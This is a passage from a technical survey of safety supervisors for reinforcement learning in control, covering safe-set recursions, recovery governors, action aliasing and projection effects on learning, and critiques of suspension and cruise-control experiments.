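A small made-up system shows how this can go wrong. Suppose $x' = 2x + 2 + u$ when $x \le 0$ and $x' = 2x$ when $x > 0$, where the action $u$ is between 0 and 1 and $x$ must stay between −1 and 1. From −1, the next state is $u$. If $u = 0$, the state after that is at least 2, which is a violation. If $u = 0.001$, the state doubles at every step and stays below 1 for another nine steps. A smaller positive $u$ can keep the system safe for any finite number of steps, so −1 is in every $k$-step safe set, even though no action keeps the system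 safe forever.

The sudden jump in the dynamics at $x = 0$ causes this. Compactness from some $k$ onwards is enough to guarantee the condition, and it typically holds when the dynamics are continuous and the sets of allowed states, actions and disturbances are compact. The carriage's dynamics have no such jump, because the two spring rules give the same force at 1.75 m. An engineer whose system does have a jump, for instance when a gear engages, has to check the condition.

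### Stopping the recursion too early

A supervisor that uses $X_k$ instead of $X_\infty$ can accept states that are already lost, as in the example of the car at a gap of 5 m. It can also steer a safe car into such a state.

In the 2020 car model, with its steps of 0.25 s and braking limit of 2 m/s², a car closing at 8 m/s needs a gap of 18 m. Suppose the engineers stop at $X_{10}$, for which 15.75 m is enough. The car is at exactly 18 m and the learner proposes to coast. Coasting leads to a gap of 16 m at the same closing speed, which is outside $X_{10}$, so the supervisor allows it. From there, the gap after $j$ steps of full braking is

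$$16 - 2j + \frac{j^2}{16}$$

This is 2.25 m after ten steps and 1.56 m after eleven, below the minimum of 2 m.

Even full braking from 16 m leads to a state inside $X_{10}$, so the supervisor has no allowed action at the next step. This happens 2.75 s before the gap falls below the limit.

The 2020 condition for using a finite $k$ was that the system can never get from the zero state to a state in $X_\infty$ but outside $X_k$. Li and colleagues also require the system to start outside $X_k$, in a state reachable from zero. These conditions suit systems that settle by themselves. For example, with $x' = 0.5x + u$ and actions between −1 and 1, the state can never get further than 2 from zero, so errors in $X_k$ beyond that distance don't matter.

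A car does not settle by itself, and accelerating for long enough takes it to any speed. It can therefore reach every combination of gap and relative speed, so no finite $k$ meets the condition. Engineers then have to rely on a limit on the closing speed. They can also stop if a pass adds nothing to the set, because later passes will add nothing either.

The 2021 and 2022 papers say only that $k$ should be sufficiently large. The 2021 experiment used $k = 10$ with steps of half a second, a horizon of five seconds. Counting only the distance to the lead car, that is enough for closing speeds of up to 7.5 m/s when the lead car brakes at its limit. At 9 m/s a car needs 27 m, but $X_{10}$ would include a gap of 26.25 m. The experiment's exclusion zone depends on headway, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but the paper doesn't argue that ten steps are enough for it. The 2022 example used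 $k = 60$ with steps of 0.1 s, a horizon of six seconds.

### What else has to be true

The promise holds only if the system starts in the safe set. In training this is easy, since the 2021 algorithm picks a safe initial state for every run. On a road, another car can change lanes and appear 8 m ahead while the follower is 6 m/s faster. The gap then jumps from one step to the next, and a bound on the lead car's acceleration doesn't account for that jump. The supervisor has to start again from a state outside the safe set.

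It also has to know the state. The 2022 paper says outright that it assumes the current state and mode are known, but a radar measures gap and speed with some error. Take the 2020 car at a measured gap of 6 m and a measured closing speed of 4 m/s, which is on the edge of the safe set. If the true closing speed is 4.2 m/s, full braking leaves a gap of only 1.6 m instead of 2 m. Engineers can allow for errors of known size. If the measured state is $\hat{x} = x + e$, it follows

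$$\hat{x}(k+1) = A\hat{x}(k) + Bu(k) + Ew(k) + e(k+1) - Ae(k)$$

The last two terms act like one more bounded disturbance. The robust recursion therefore still works as long as the engineers also enlarge the exclusion zone by the possible error, but the safe set shrinks again.

The following car must be able to brake at least as hard as it can in the model. If a wet road cuts its braking from 3 to 2 m/s² while the lead car can still brake at 1.5 m/s², the gap needed at a closing speed of 6 m/s rises from 12 m to 36 m.

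The proof covers only the moments at which the supervisor measures the state, not the time between them. For the 2020 car this hardly matters, because the gap can fall at most 1.6 cm below the limit between two samples that respect it. But the robot in the same paper has one-second steps. Suppose it is at $(-1,\,1.5)$, moving right at 2 m/s, and the obstacle is again the diamond with $|p_1| + |p_2| < 2$. Without acceleration, it will be at $(1,\,1.5)$ one second later. Both points are outside the diamond, so the supervisor allows the move, but halfway between them the robot is at $(0,\,1.5)$, which is inside. Shorter steps or a larger exclusion zone would prevent this.

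The solver has to finish before the next action is due. In the 2021 experiment, it took about 30 ms on average on a desktop computer, well within the half-second step. But a guarantee depends on the slowest case, and branch and bound can take much longer in some states than in others. A practical system would need a fallback for when the solver is late, such as the safe-mode action from the bisection method. Even when the solver finishes in time, the delay introduces an error, because the model assumes that the action takes effect at the moment of measurement. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, for example, the gap shrinks by 18 cm in 30 ms.

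Finally, the exclusion zone has to match the real danger. In the 2021 experiment, a violation is a headway below 1 second or above 2 seconds, with any speed under 5 m/s counted as 5 m/s. The lower limit guards against a rear-end collision. The upper limit forces the supervisor to speed up the follower if the lead car speeds away, and nothing in the model keeps it within the speed limit. The model also leaves out the car behind, so a supervisor that meets its specification can still cause an accident by braking too hard for that car to stop in time.

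### When no safe action is left

If one of these conditions fails, the correction problem may have no solution, and the action governor's theory doesn't cover what to do then. *A Unified Safety Protection and Extension Governor* (Li, Li and Kolmanovsky, 2023) describes a supervisor for this situation. If any actions keep the system safe forever, the supervisor applies the one closest to the proposal, like an ordinary action governor. If there are none, it searches for the action that delays the first violation the longest. The extra time may let the disturbance subside or another safety system react.

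The supervisor uses a series of sets of states. $S_0$ contains the states that respect the constraints now. $S_k$ contains the states in $S_0$ from which some action leads into $S_{k-1}$ under every allowed disturbance, so the system can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. $S_\infty$ is a set in which the system can stay safe forever. The supervisor tries to keep the next state in $S_\infty$ or, if that is impossible, in $S_k$ for the largest possible $k$.

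Trying each $k$ in turn is slow, partly because solvers often take a long time to establish that a problem has no solution. Li and colleagues combine all the attempts into one problem that always has a solution:

$$\min_{u,\,\varepsilon}\ \|u - u_\phi\|_S^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K+1} \theta^{\,K+2-k}\, \phi(\varepsilon_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(x,u) \le \varepsilon_k, \quad 0 \le \varepsilon_0 \le \varepsilon_1 \le \dots \le \varepsilon_{K+1}$$

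The condition $g_k(x,u) \le 0$ means that the action leads into $S_k$ whatever the disturbance, and the last condition, $k = K+1$, stands for $S_\infty$. Each $\varepsilon_k$ measures how far the action misses $S_k$. The weight on $\varepsilon_k$ falls as $k$ grows. With $\theta = 2$ and $K = 8$, the values in the paper's example, the penalty per unit is 1,024 for missing $S_0$ and 2 for missing $S_\infty$. The solver therefore relaxes the long-term targets first.

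The penalty function is $\phi(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon + 0.01\,\varepsilon^2$. Its linear part penalises even tiny misses enough that, with large enough weights, the solver brings $\varepsilon_k$ to exactly zero wherever possible. A purely quadratic penalty would be almost flat near zero, so the solver would leave small misses to stay closer to the proposal. The small quadratic term makes the solution unique. If an action leading into $S_\infty$ exists, all the $\varepsilon_k$ are zero and only the distance to the proposal is left to minimise. The proof requires $\theta$ to be large enough and some technical conditions to hold. For linear systems with convex constraints, the problem is an ordinary quadratic programme.

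Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that could brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², using time steps of 0.25 s. They assumed the lead car's acceleration stayed within ±1 m/s². The gap between the cars had to stay between 10 and 20 m. The supervised controller always proposed coasting.

In one run, the car started outside $S_\infty$, with a gap of 15 m closing at 4 m/s while the lead car braked at 1 m/s². The supervisor braked fully at every step, and the gap fell below the 10 m limit at step 7, the latest step possible. Coasting would have broken the limit at step 5, half a second earlier. The largest $k$ with $\varepsilon_k = 0$ was 5 at the start and dropped by one at each step, so the supervisor had correctly predicted the time of the violation from the beginning.

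The violation was certain only because the lead car kept braking. A hand calculation with the same model shows that if the lead car had stopped braking after half a second, full braking by the car behind would have kept the gap just above 10 m.

In another run, the car started safely at 15 m with matched speeds, but the lead car's acceleration went outside the assumed bounds between steps 6 and 10, which pushed the state out of $S_\infty$. The supervisor switched to delaying a violation, and once the lead car was back within its bounds, it steered the state back into $S_\infty$. Solving the combined problem took 46.5 ms per step on average on a laptop. Trying each $k$ separately took 2.18 s, almost nine times the length of a step.

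The method ranks actions by the time until the first violation, but a later violation can be worse than an earlier one. When a car follows another car, braking both delays the impact and softens it. For a robot among several obstacles, the action that delays a collision the longest might not be the one that makes it least severe. The paper's sets are also convex, so an obstacle in the middle of the allowed region would require the yes/no variables again.

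*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that leaves room for recovery. The engineers compute a set that would withstand an artificial disturbance, but treat only a scaled-down copy of it as safe. If the state leaves the copy but stays in the original set, the filter is guaranteed to bring it back. For example, if the original set runs from −10 to 10 and the scale is 0.8, the filter keeps the state between −8 and 8 and can recover from anywhere between −10 and 10. A larger artificial disturbance allows a smaller scale, which widens the recovery zone but makes the filter more restrictive in normal operation. The extension governor needs no such reserve, but it cannot guarantee recovery.

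## What does the learner learn when its actions are changed?

Even when a supervisor keeps the system safe, it complicates learning. Suppose the learner proposes coasting, the supervisor brakes instead, and the learner then observes a new state and a reward. The learner can attribute the result to the coasting it proposed or to the braking that actually happened. This choice affects which policy it learns and whether that policy is safe without the supervisor.

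### Crediting the proposal

The 2021 algorithm of Li and colleagues credits the proposal. It uses neural-fitted Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values, and explores with occasional random accelerations from its list. After the supervisor has turned a proposal $u$ into the applied action $u_{\text{safe}}$, the learner updates its estimate:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow \lambda\,Q(x,u) + (1-\lambda)\left[R(x,u_{\text{safe}}) + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u')\right]$$

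The value on the left is for the proposed action, but the reward and the next state $x'$ come from the applied action. The learner stores the state, the proposed action and the new value, and retrains the network on these records at the end of each training episode.

This looks like a mistake, because coasting did not cause that next state. But the learner has no equations of motion for the record to contradict. It only estimates what happens after it makes a given proposal in a given state, and the supervisor's correction is part of what happens. If $\varphi(x,u)$ is the action the supervisor applies, the learner faces a system with the dynamics and reward

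$$x' = f\big(x,\varphi(x,u),w\big), \qquad r_\varphi(x,u) = r\big(x,\varphi(x,u)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $w$ is the disturbance. If the disturbance is random and its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, this is an ordinary decision problem, and Q-learning works on it without any change.

If the supervisor had a memory, the learner would need to observe that memory as well as the state. The generalized action governor, for example, has to keep its last target while the state is outside its set, so the same proposed action in the same state can have different results depending on that target.

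### Many proposals with one value

Once the learner has estimated its values perfectly, each proposal is worth exactly as much as the action the supervisor applies in its place:

$$Q_\varphi(x,u) = Q_\varphi\big(x,\varphi(x,u)\big)$$

For the 2020 car at a gap of 6.5 m and closing at 4 m/s, every proposed acceleration from −0.94 to 2 m/s², almost three quarters of the available range, therefore has the same value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this *action aliasing*.

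These ties do no harm while the supervisor is in place, because the car brakes the same way whichever tied proposal the learner picks. Without the supervisor, they can cause a crash. If braking at 0.94 m/s² is best, small errors in the network decide which tied proposal gets the highest estimate, and that proposal could be full acceleration.

The learner may even have a good reason to prefer an unsafe proposal. Suppose it chooses accelerations in steps of 0.5 m/s² and the reward favours gentle braking. A safe proposal of −1 makes the car brake at 1 m/s², while the supervisor changes an unsafe proposal of −0.5 so that the car brakes at 0.94 m/s². The learner would correctly find that proposing −0.5 earns more reward, but a policy that followed this estimate without a supervisor would enter an unrecoverable state.

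The learned policy will propose a safe action where the best action lies well inside the allowed range, but the training gives no reason to expect this in every state. Li and colleagues validated their trained policy only with the supervisor running, so their results don't show how it would behave without the supervisor. They hoped that hiding the corrections from the learner would help it converge, because it would keep exploring all actions, but they did not compare this with another way of storing the data.

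### Crediting the applied action

Li, Chu and Kalabić's 2019 design is intended to produce a policy that is safe on its own. When the supervisor corrects an action, the learner stores the corrected action with the state and reward that followed.

With that record alone, the learner would have no results for unsafe actions, so the network would estimate their values by extrapolating from safe ones. Li, Chu and Kalabić therefore add an imaginary experience that pairs the rejected action with a penalty of $-G$, so the learner is penalized for the action without taking it. They set $G$ to 100.

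They also charge for the effort needed to stay safe. For an admissible action $a$, the reward is

$$r = -c(x) - \alpha\,E(x,a)$$

where $c$ is the ordinary cost and $E$ is the smallest total of later corrections that would keep the system within its limits. The supervisor already computes $E$ when it checks the action. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2 for one of their learners and 0.5 for a more cautious one.

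### One correction in both memories

If the car at 6.5 m in the earlier example drives at 10 m/s, its headway is 0.65 s, and the headway reward from 2021 is $-(0.65-1.5)^2 = -0.72$. The learner proposes to coast, but the supervisor brakes at 0.94 m/s². The reward depends only on the state, so the action affects this record only through the next state.

The 2019 supervisor would choose a random admissible action, but suppose that it also happens to choose −0.94. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that the underlying controller coasts, although the real method requires one that stabilises the car. The car then needs eight more steps of full braking at 2 m/s², which makes $E = 16$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the effort costs 3.2. The designs use these data:

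| Record | Action credited | Reward | Next gap | Next closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 m/s² | −0.72 | 5.53 m | 3.76 m/s |
| 2019, real | −0.94 m/s² | −3.92 | 5.53 m | 3.76 m/s |
| 2019, imaginary | 0 m/s² | −100 | 5.53 m | 3.76 m/s |

The 2021 learner converts its row into a Q-value before storing it. With made-up values of $\lambda = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, an old estimate of −4 and a best value of −5 in the next state, the new estimate for coasting is

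$$0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times \big(-0.72 + 0.9 \times (-5)\big) = -4.61$$

The imaginary record contains the state that braking led to, because the state that coasting would have led to was never observed. The two 2019 records therefore have the same next state and the same future value, but their rewards differ by about 96. The rejected action will still come out worse than its replacement as long as $G$ is larger than the ordinary cost plus the charge for effort.

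With exact estimates, the imaginary penalty doesn't change which safe action is best, because the best policy never incurs it, but the penalty for effort can. If the car had braked fully at once, it would have needed only 14 m/s² of later corrections instead of 16, raising its reward by 0.4. The learner therefore has an incentive to brake early even where the original objective would favour waiting.

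The penalty also makes the values change abruptly between similar actions. Braking at 0.95 m/s² is allowed, but braking at 0.93 m/s² incurs a penalty of 100. A neural network tends to smooth out such a jump, so it can underestimate the value of some safe actions and overestimate the value of some unsafe ones. When Li, Chu and Kalabić tested their policies without the supervisor, one still violated the limits occasionally.

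### Charging for the size of the correction

A constant penalty gives the learner no direction, because a proposal just beyond the edge costs as much as one far beyond it. Many designs that treat the supervisor as part of the environment instead subtract a penalty that grows with the correction:

$$h = w\,\|u - u_{\text{safe}}\|^2$$

For the car at 6.5 m, this penalty is $0.89w$ for coasting and $8.65w$ for full acceleration. The tied proposals now have different values, which rise as the proposals get closer to the allowed range. A policy that directly proposes the best safe action is not penalised, so with exact learning the penalty breaks the ties without changing the best behaviour. A policy that picks its actions at random around an average is penalised near the edge of the allowed range, because some of its proposals fall outside it, and this pushes the average further inside. According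 to *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, earlier experiments found that learners with proportional penalties often did better than learners with constant penalties or none, and later tests on real quadrotors confirmed this.

### Projection can pick the wrong safe action

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the supervisor can make the final policy worse. They considered a learner whose Q-values are accurate only for safe actions. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate, and the supervisor projects this choice onto the safe set by applying the closest safe action, which may not be the most valuable safe action.

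The robot in front of the diamond-shaped obstacle shows why. To pass the upper left face, it needs an acceleration with $u_2 - u_1 \ge 1$, where $u_1$ is along its path and $u_2$ is upwards. Suppose the value of an action, apart from a constant, is

$$Q(u) = -u_1^2 - 4u_2^2$$

Without the obstacle, the best action is zero. The projection changes this to the closest safe action, $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, which has a value of −1.25. But the best safe action on this side is $(-0.8,\,0.2)$, which has a value of −0.8. Steering lowers the value more than braking does here, so the robot should brake more and steer less than it does under the projection.

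A matrix $S$ that weighted steering changes four times as heavily would have given the right answer. But the correct weights generally depend on the Q-values, which vary by state and which the learner is still estimating.

Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection and maximising Q directly over the set $\mathbb{S}(x)$ of safe actions:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(x) = \arg\max_{u \in \mathbb{S}(x)} Q(x,u)$$

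They prove that this policy is the best safe one if the Q-values are correct for safe actions. The update formula also has to take its maximum over only the safe actions in the next state. Otherwise, it might use a meaningless estimate for an action the learner has never been able to try.

The 2021 design avoids the problem in a different way. Its learner assigns each reward to the action it proposed, even if the supervisor changed that action. It therefore finds that proposing zero is worth −1.25, the value of the projected action, and that proposing $(-0.8,\,0.2)$ is worth −0.8. So it learns to propose the second action, which the supervisor leaves unchanged. Projection does no lasting harm when the learned values already include the supervisor's corrections, as they do here, but it is harmful when the learner chooses an action as if there were no supervisor.

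### Where policy gradients go wrong

Many learners for continuous actions use a policy network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ instead of searching for the action with the highest Q-value. They change $\theta$ in the direction that most improves the return, called the *policy gradient*. A second network, the *critic*, estimates how good the actions are. The 2019 learner works this way.

For a policy without randomness, the usual formula multiplies two effects, the change in the action when $\theta$ changes and the change in value when the action changes. A supervisor adds a step in between, because the applied action may not follow the proposal. If the robot changes its proposal slightly, the applied action can move along the edge of the safe set but not across it. Gros and colleagues show that the correct gradient includes a matrix $M$ for this step:

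$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\; M(x)\; \nabla_u A(x,u)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the performance of the supervised policy and $A$ is the *advantage*, the value of an action compared with the policy's average in that state. $M$ removes the part of the change that points across the edge. Leaving out $M$ generally biases the gradient.

In the robot example, the values at the applied action $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ improve fastest in the direction $(1,\,-4)$. This direction has two parts:

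$$(1,\,-4) = (-1.5,\,-1.5) + (2.5,\,-2.5)$$

The first part runs along the edge, towards the best safe action. The second runs straight into the unsafe side. The supervisor would cancel it, so following it would not change what the robot does in this state. But the network uses the same parameters in many states, so this useless change can make its actions worse in others.

Including $M$ can also stop the policy from learning. With one actuator, the edge is a single point, so $M$ is zero whenever the supervisor intervenes. Suppose the car at 6.5 m should brake at 1.5 m/s², but the policy proposes to coast. The supervisor makes the car brake at 0.94 m/s² and would do the same for a slightly different proposal, so the correct gradient is zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from this state, even though braking harder would be better.

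Treating the supervisor as part of the environment does not solve this, because a perfect critic then gives all the tied proposals the same value, so its gradient across the edge is also zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* tested both versions on a balancing quadrotor in a fixed state, and neither had reached the best safe action after 50 updates. An imperfect critic may do better than a perfect one, since its errors can give the flat region a slope. In the paper's wider experiments, aliasing did more damage when the supervisor was part of the policy, but with suitable penalties that version could match or outperform the other across a range of tasks.

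Random proposals give the learner some of the missing information. If the car's policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², the supervisor changes about 83% of them to exactly −0.94 m/s². The other 17% brake harder, so the learner can see whether harder braking works better.

The concentration of probability at one point causes a technical problem, because the gradient formula for random policies needs the probability density of the action, and a single point with 83% of the probability has no ordinary density. Gros and colleagues prove that the learner can use the density of its original proposal together with the advantage of the applied action:

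$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_{\text{proposed}}\,|\,x)\; A(x,u_{\text{applied}})\big]$$

This gradient is unbiased and needs no matrix, only that the learner store both actions. The 2020 paper demonstrates the random version on a small simulated system that must stay inside a circle, but doesn't compare it with an uncorrected gradient, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bias matters in practice.

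### When supervision costs nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a supervisor need not reduce the performance a learner can eventually reach. They call a supervisor perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the largest possible safe set:

- It always applies an action that keeps the system in that set.
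- It leaves every such action unchanged.

The best possible return under supervision equals the best return of any safe policy. When a policy learns under supervision, the actions that reach the system form a safe policy with the same rewards, so the supervised policy can't do better than the best safe policy. The supervisor changes none of the best safe policy's actions, so that policy earns just as much under supervision. Therefore, if a learner gets within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best supervised return, the actions applied to the system also earn a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

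The argument works for any replacement action that keeps the system in the safe set, not only the closest safe action, because its two steps rely only on the two conditions above. However, the choice of replacement can affect how quickly the learner improves and how the car drives during training. The learned policy may still propose unsafe actions and rely on the supervisor to correct them, so the result holds only if the same supervisor stays in place after training.

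The theorem also requires that training start in the safe set, that the rewards be bounded, and that the system, rewards and supervisor not change over time. The 2021 cruise control task meets some of these conditions. For example, its headway limits keep the rewards in the safe set between −6.25 and 0. But the lead car follows recorded city traffic, and its next acceleration depends on more than the gap and the two speeds, so the rewards the learner can expect from the same state can differ from one moment to another.

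The theorem shows that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges under supervision. It does not guarantee that a particular learner will find the best policy. Learners with neural networks have no convergence guarantee in general, and the flat values described above can still slow their learning.

### A safe set that excludes the best policy

One possible objection is that supervisors rarely use the largest safe set. They use one that a computer can handle, and the best policy may need states outside it.

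This objection is right, and it is consistent with the theorem. With a smaller set, the same two-step argument shows only that the learner can reach the best policy within that set. Suppose a crude calculation allowed only headways of 1.8 s or more, and the target was 1.5 s. The best possible reward would be −0.09 per step, or −0.9 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. More training could not improve on this, but a set that included 1.5 s would allow a reward of zero.

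The recursion in the action governor papers gives the largest safe set only for the model and the assumed disturbances, so overcautious bounds can still exclude the best policy. The theorem therefore makes performance depend on the engineer who computes the set rather than on the learner. If the largest set excludes a policy, no controller could follow that policy and still guarantee safety. But if the engineer has computed a smaller set, a better model or more computation may make it possible to include the policy.

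### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. A small wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle in the other. Hitting a pillar or crossing the surrounding wall counted as a violation.

The robot has more than 40 observed quantities, far too many to compute an exact safe set on a grid. Oh and colleagues therefore trained neural networks in a simulator to estimate which states are safe and to provide a fallback policy. They used these networks to build two supervisors. One relies on the network's estimate of whether a state is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the robot reaches a known safe state, such as standing still, within a fixed time. Both replace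 a rejected action with the fallback action.

The experiments compared the supervised learners with two others. *Constrained Policy Optimization* limits the expected amount of violation. The other learner's run ended after a violation, so it missed all later rewards in that run. Each method trained five times, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

The supervisor that simulated the fallback had no violations in either task. The one that relied on the network's estimate had some, but fewer than both unsupervised methods. On the goal task, the two supervised learners earned nearly the same return, and Constrained Policy Optimization reached a similar return only after much longer training. On the circle task, the learner with the simulated fallback learned fastest and earned clearly more than the others. Fast driving near the circle often leads to the wall, so the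 supervisor probably prevented many useless attempts.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem directly, because neither supervisor is perfect. The simulated check can reject a safe action when the fallback policy is too weak to stop the robot in time. In the tests, an approximate supervisor was good enough on two tasks. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the supervisors' training, which took place in a simulator.

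### Using the model near a correction

A learner's values are valid only for the supervisor it trained with. If an engineer adds an obstacle after training, a new safe set keeps the system away from it, but the old policy may repeatedly propose actions that drive toward it.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use a model to correct the values at that point. Their learner, Dyna-Q, already uses a model of the system to create extra training data. The method works as follows:

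1. Check whether the learned policy would stay safe for the next $N$ steps. If so, follow it.
2. If not, copy the Q-values of all states the system can reach within $N+1$ steps.
3. Simulate many actions in these states, replace the unsafe ones as the supervisor would, and update the copied values with the results.
4. Choose an action from the copy, with an occasional random choice, and let the supervisor check it before the system moves.

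Suppose a robot on a grid wants to move right, but a new obstacle blocks its way. A simple supervisor makes it stop. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the robot proposes the same move and stays there forever. In the copy, however, a robot that tries to move right loses one point for time and stays in place. If moving right was worth 40 and moving up 38, moving up becomes the better choice after about 15 updates with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

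Jin and colleagues tried this on two small grids. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned path, and in the other, a gate on the path stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the average number of steps the robot took, divided by the smallest number possible:

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that stops the robot | stuck | 1.000 |
| Learner retrained on the new grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |
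| Local update, $N=0$ | stuck | 1.073 |
| Local update, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Local update, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.050 |

Stopping worked perfectly at the gate only because the gate soon opened. With a horizon of $N=0$, the robot looped among the new obstacles. A longer horizon helped it find a way out, but increased the computing time per step on that grid from 1.15 s for $N=1$ to 1.76 s for $N=2$. Most of the remaining detours came from the occasional random moves.

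The local values approach the best safe values if the model is complete, the obstacles don't move, the horizon covers every state the robot can reach, and there are enough updates with suitable settings. The action governor already has a model of the dynamics, so a similar update could help its learner after a change in the exclusion zone. But the learner would also need a formula for the reward and would no longer be model-free. A car has continuous states, so the method could not simply copy a table of values. Jin and colleagues leave the extension to continuous systems for future work.

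## What have the experiments shown?

If the supervisor's assumptions hold, the proof already rules out violations. These assumptions hold in most of the published simulations, because the simulated system follows the same equations and disturbance bounds as the supervisor's model. A run without violations therefore mainly confirms that the software works. The experiments are more useful for questions the proof doesn't cover, such as how well the learner performs, whether its policy is safe without the supervisor, and whether the method works on a physical machine.

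### A suspension with the supervisor switched off

In 2019, Li, Chu and Kalabić trained their suspension learners under supervision, then switched the supervisor off for the tests. The violation rates therefore measure how well the learners had learned to avoid violations on their own, and don't show how many the supervisor could prevent.

The experiments used a simulated quarter of a car, with a body on top of one wheel and a spring, a damper and a motor in between. The limits came from a laboratory rig, the Quanser Active Suspension Station. The body's vertical acceleration had to stay within ±2 m/s² and the motor's force within ±10 N. Neither the suspension's extension nor the tyre's compression could exceed 1.5 cm. The simulated road had constant random roughness and occasional jumps lasting ten steps, which represented potholes and speed bumps.

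The supervisor allowed for one jump of limited length and assumed that no other would follow. Li, Chu and Kalabić acknowledge that this assumption makes no sense in theory, since a new jump can begin at any time. The assumption works in practice if jumps are rare enough for the effect of one to fade before the next begins. The violations they saw usually came from several jumps close together.

For this reason they trained two learners. The performance-seeking one could change the standard controller's command by up to 2 in either direction. The cautious one could change it by only 1, paid more for the effort of staying safe, and also observed whether a jump had occurred in the last step. Each trained for 100 episodes of 500 steps. A third controller combined them, using the cautious learner after a jump and the performance-seeking one otherwise. All three, and the standard controller alone,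 then drove 500 test episodes with the same random roads:

| Controller | Violation rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-seeking learner | 1.9% | −16.04 |
| Cautious learner | 0.0% | −24.01 |
| Combination | 0.0% | −23.14 |
| Standard controller | 1.8% | −23.61 |

The learners only add corrections to the standard controller's command, so a learner that always proposed a correction of zero would have scored the same as the standard controller. The cautious learner must therefore have learned corrections that prevent violations. The performance-seeking learner improved the return by about a third but was no safer than the standard controller. The combination was safer than the standard controller, but its return was only 2% higher.

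If 1.8% means nine episodes out of 500, the difference in safety is probably real, because two equally safe controllers on the same roads would produce a split of nine failures to none in only about one in 250 such comparisons. But 1.9% of 500 is 9.5 episodes, so the published rates can't all be simple shares of 500 episodes, and Li, Chu and Kalabić don't explain how they counted. A controller with no failures in 500 episodes could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

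Short tests can miss rare violations. During training, Li, Chu and Kalabić stopped after every five episodes to test each learner on five more. The performance-seeking learner violated no limits in these tests after its 20th training episode, but it failed the longer test. A policy that violates the limits in 1.9% of episodes will pass a five-episode test 91% of the time.

The returns in the table are harder to compare than they look. A violation ended the episode early, so the averages include only episodes without one. This puts the cautious learner and the combination at a disadvantage, because their averages include the difficult roads on which the other two failed. The return is also the sum of the training rewards, which include a penalty for effort. If the tests used each learner's own reward, the −16.04 and the −24.01 are on different scales, because the cautious learner's penalty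 for the same effort was two and a half times as large.

The standard controller was also at a disadvantage. It was a *linear quadratic regulator*, a controller whose fixed gains minimise a weighted sum of squares. Its weights penalised suspension travel and tyre deflection but not the body's acceleration, which the learners had to reduce. Some of the learners' advantage may therefore come from having the right objective. A regulator that also penalised body acceleration would have been a better comparison.

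Finally, Li, Chu and Kalabić write that no violations happened with the supervisor in training or validation. They give no figures for training, and their test results contradict the claim for the performance-seeking learner.

### Car following with the supervisor left on

In the 2021 cruise control experiment, which has the opposite design, Li and colleagues report violations during training and left the supervisor on when they validated the trained policy. They repeated the training 20 times with and without the supervisor. In each run, the lead car drove 30-second segments chosen at random from the FTP75 driving cycle.

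The supervised car never broke the headway limits, in training or in validation. Without the supervisor, the learner broke them often at first, and its trained policy still did so occasionally. Both policies followed the lead car's speed and kept a satisfactory headway.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the supervisor. Both learners started from a controller that aimed for a headway of 2.5 seconds, which is outside the allowed range of 1 to 2 seconds. At 20 m/s, that headway is a gap of 50 m, while the largest allowed gap is 40 m. The unsupervised learner was therefore bound to break the limits until its policy had changed enough, even without exploration. A starting policy inside the limits would have shown how many violations exploration itself causes.

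The headway reward also included no penalty for violations, so the unsupervised learner had no information about where the limits were. A penalty could not have prevented the first violation, but it would probably have reduced later ones.

Li and colleagues also found that the supervised learner improved faster and that its rewards varied less. The starting policy explains part of these differences too. At a headway of 2.5 seconds, the reward is −1 per step. The supervisor keeps the headway at 2 seconds or less, where the reward is at worst −0.25 at ordinary speeds. The supervised car could therefore receive about a quarter of the penalty before any learning.

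A third test would have separated the effects of supervised training from those of supervised driving. Li and colleagues could have taken the policy trained without a supervisor and added one for validation. Under the same assumptions, that policy would also have stayed within the limits. If it had driven just as well as the policy trained with a supervisor, the only benefit of supervising the training would have been to make it safe. That would still be the main benefit for a car that learns on the road, but it would matter much less for one that learns in a simulator.

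The experiment did not test the assumed disturbance limits either. Li and colleagues derived the limits on the lead car's acceleration from FTP75 and took its speeds in training from the same cycle, so the lead car never braked harder than the supervisor's limits allowed for. The results do show that stopping the recursion at $k=10$, which has no proof behind it, caused no safety violations in this kind of traffic.

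A correction took about 30 ms on average, or 6% of the half-second step. A training episode with the supervisor took about 130 seconds, which is longer than without it. If corrections accounted for all of that time, an episode contained about 4,300 steps, or 36 minutes of simulated driving. On a real car, the same driving would take 36 minutes with or without the supervisor, because the computer would finish each correction before the next step. The supervisor therefore lengthens training only in simulation, where it is least necessary.

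### A carriage that has to land softly

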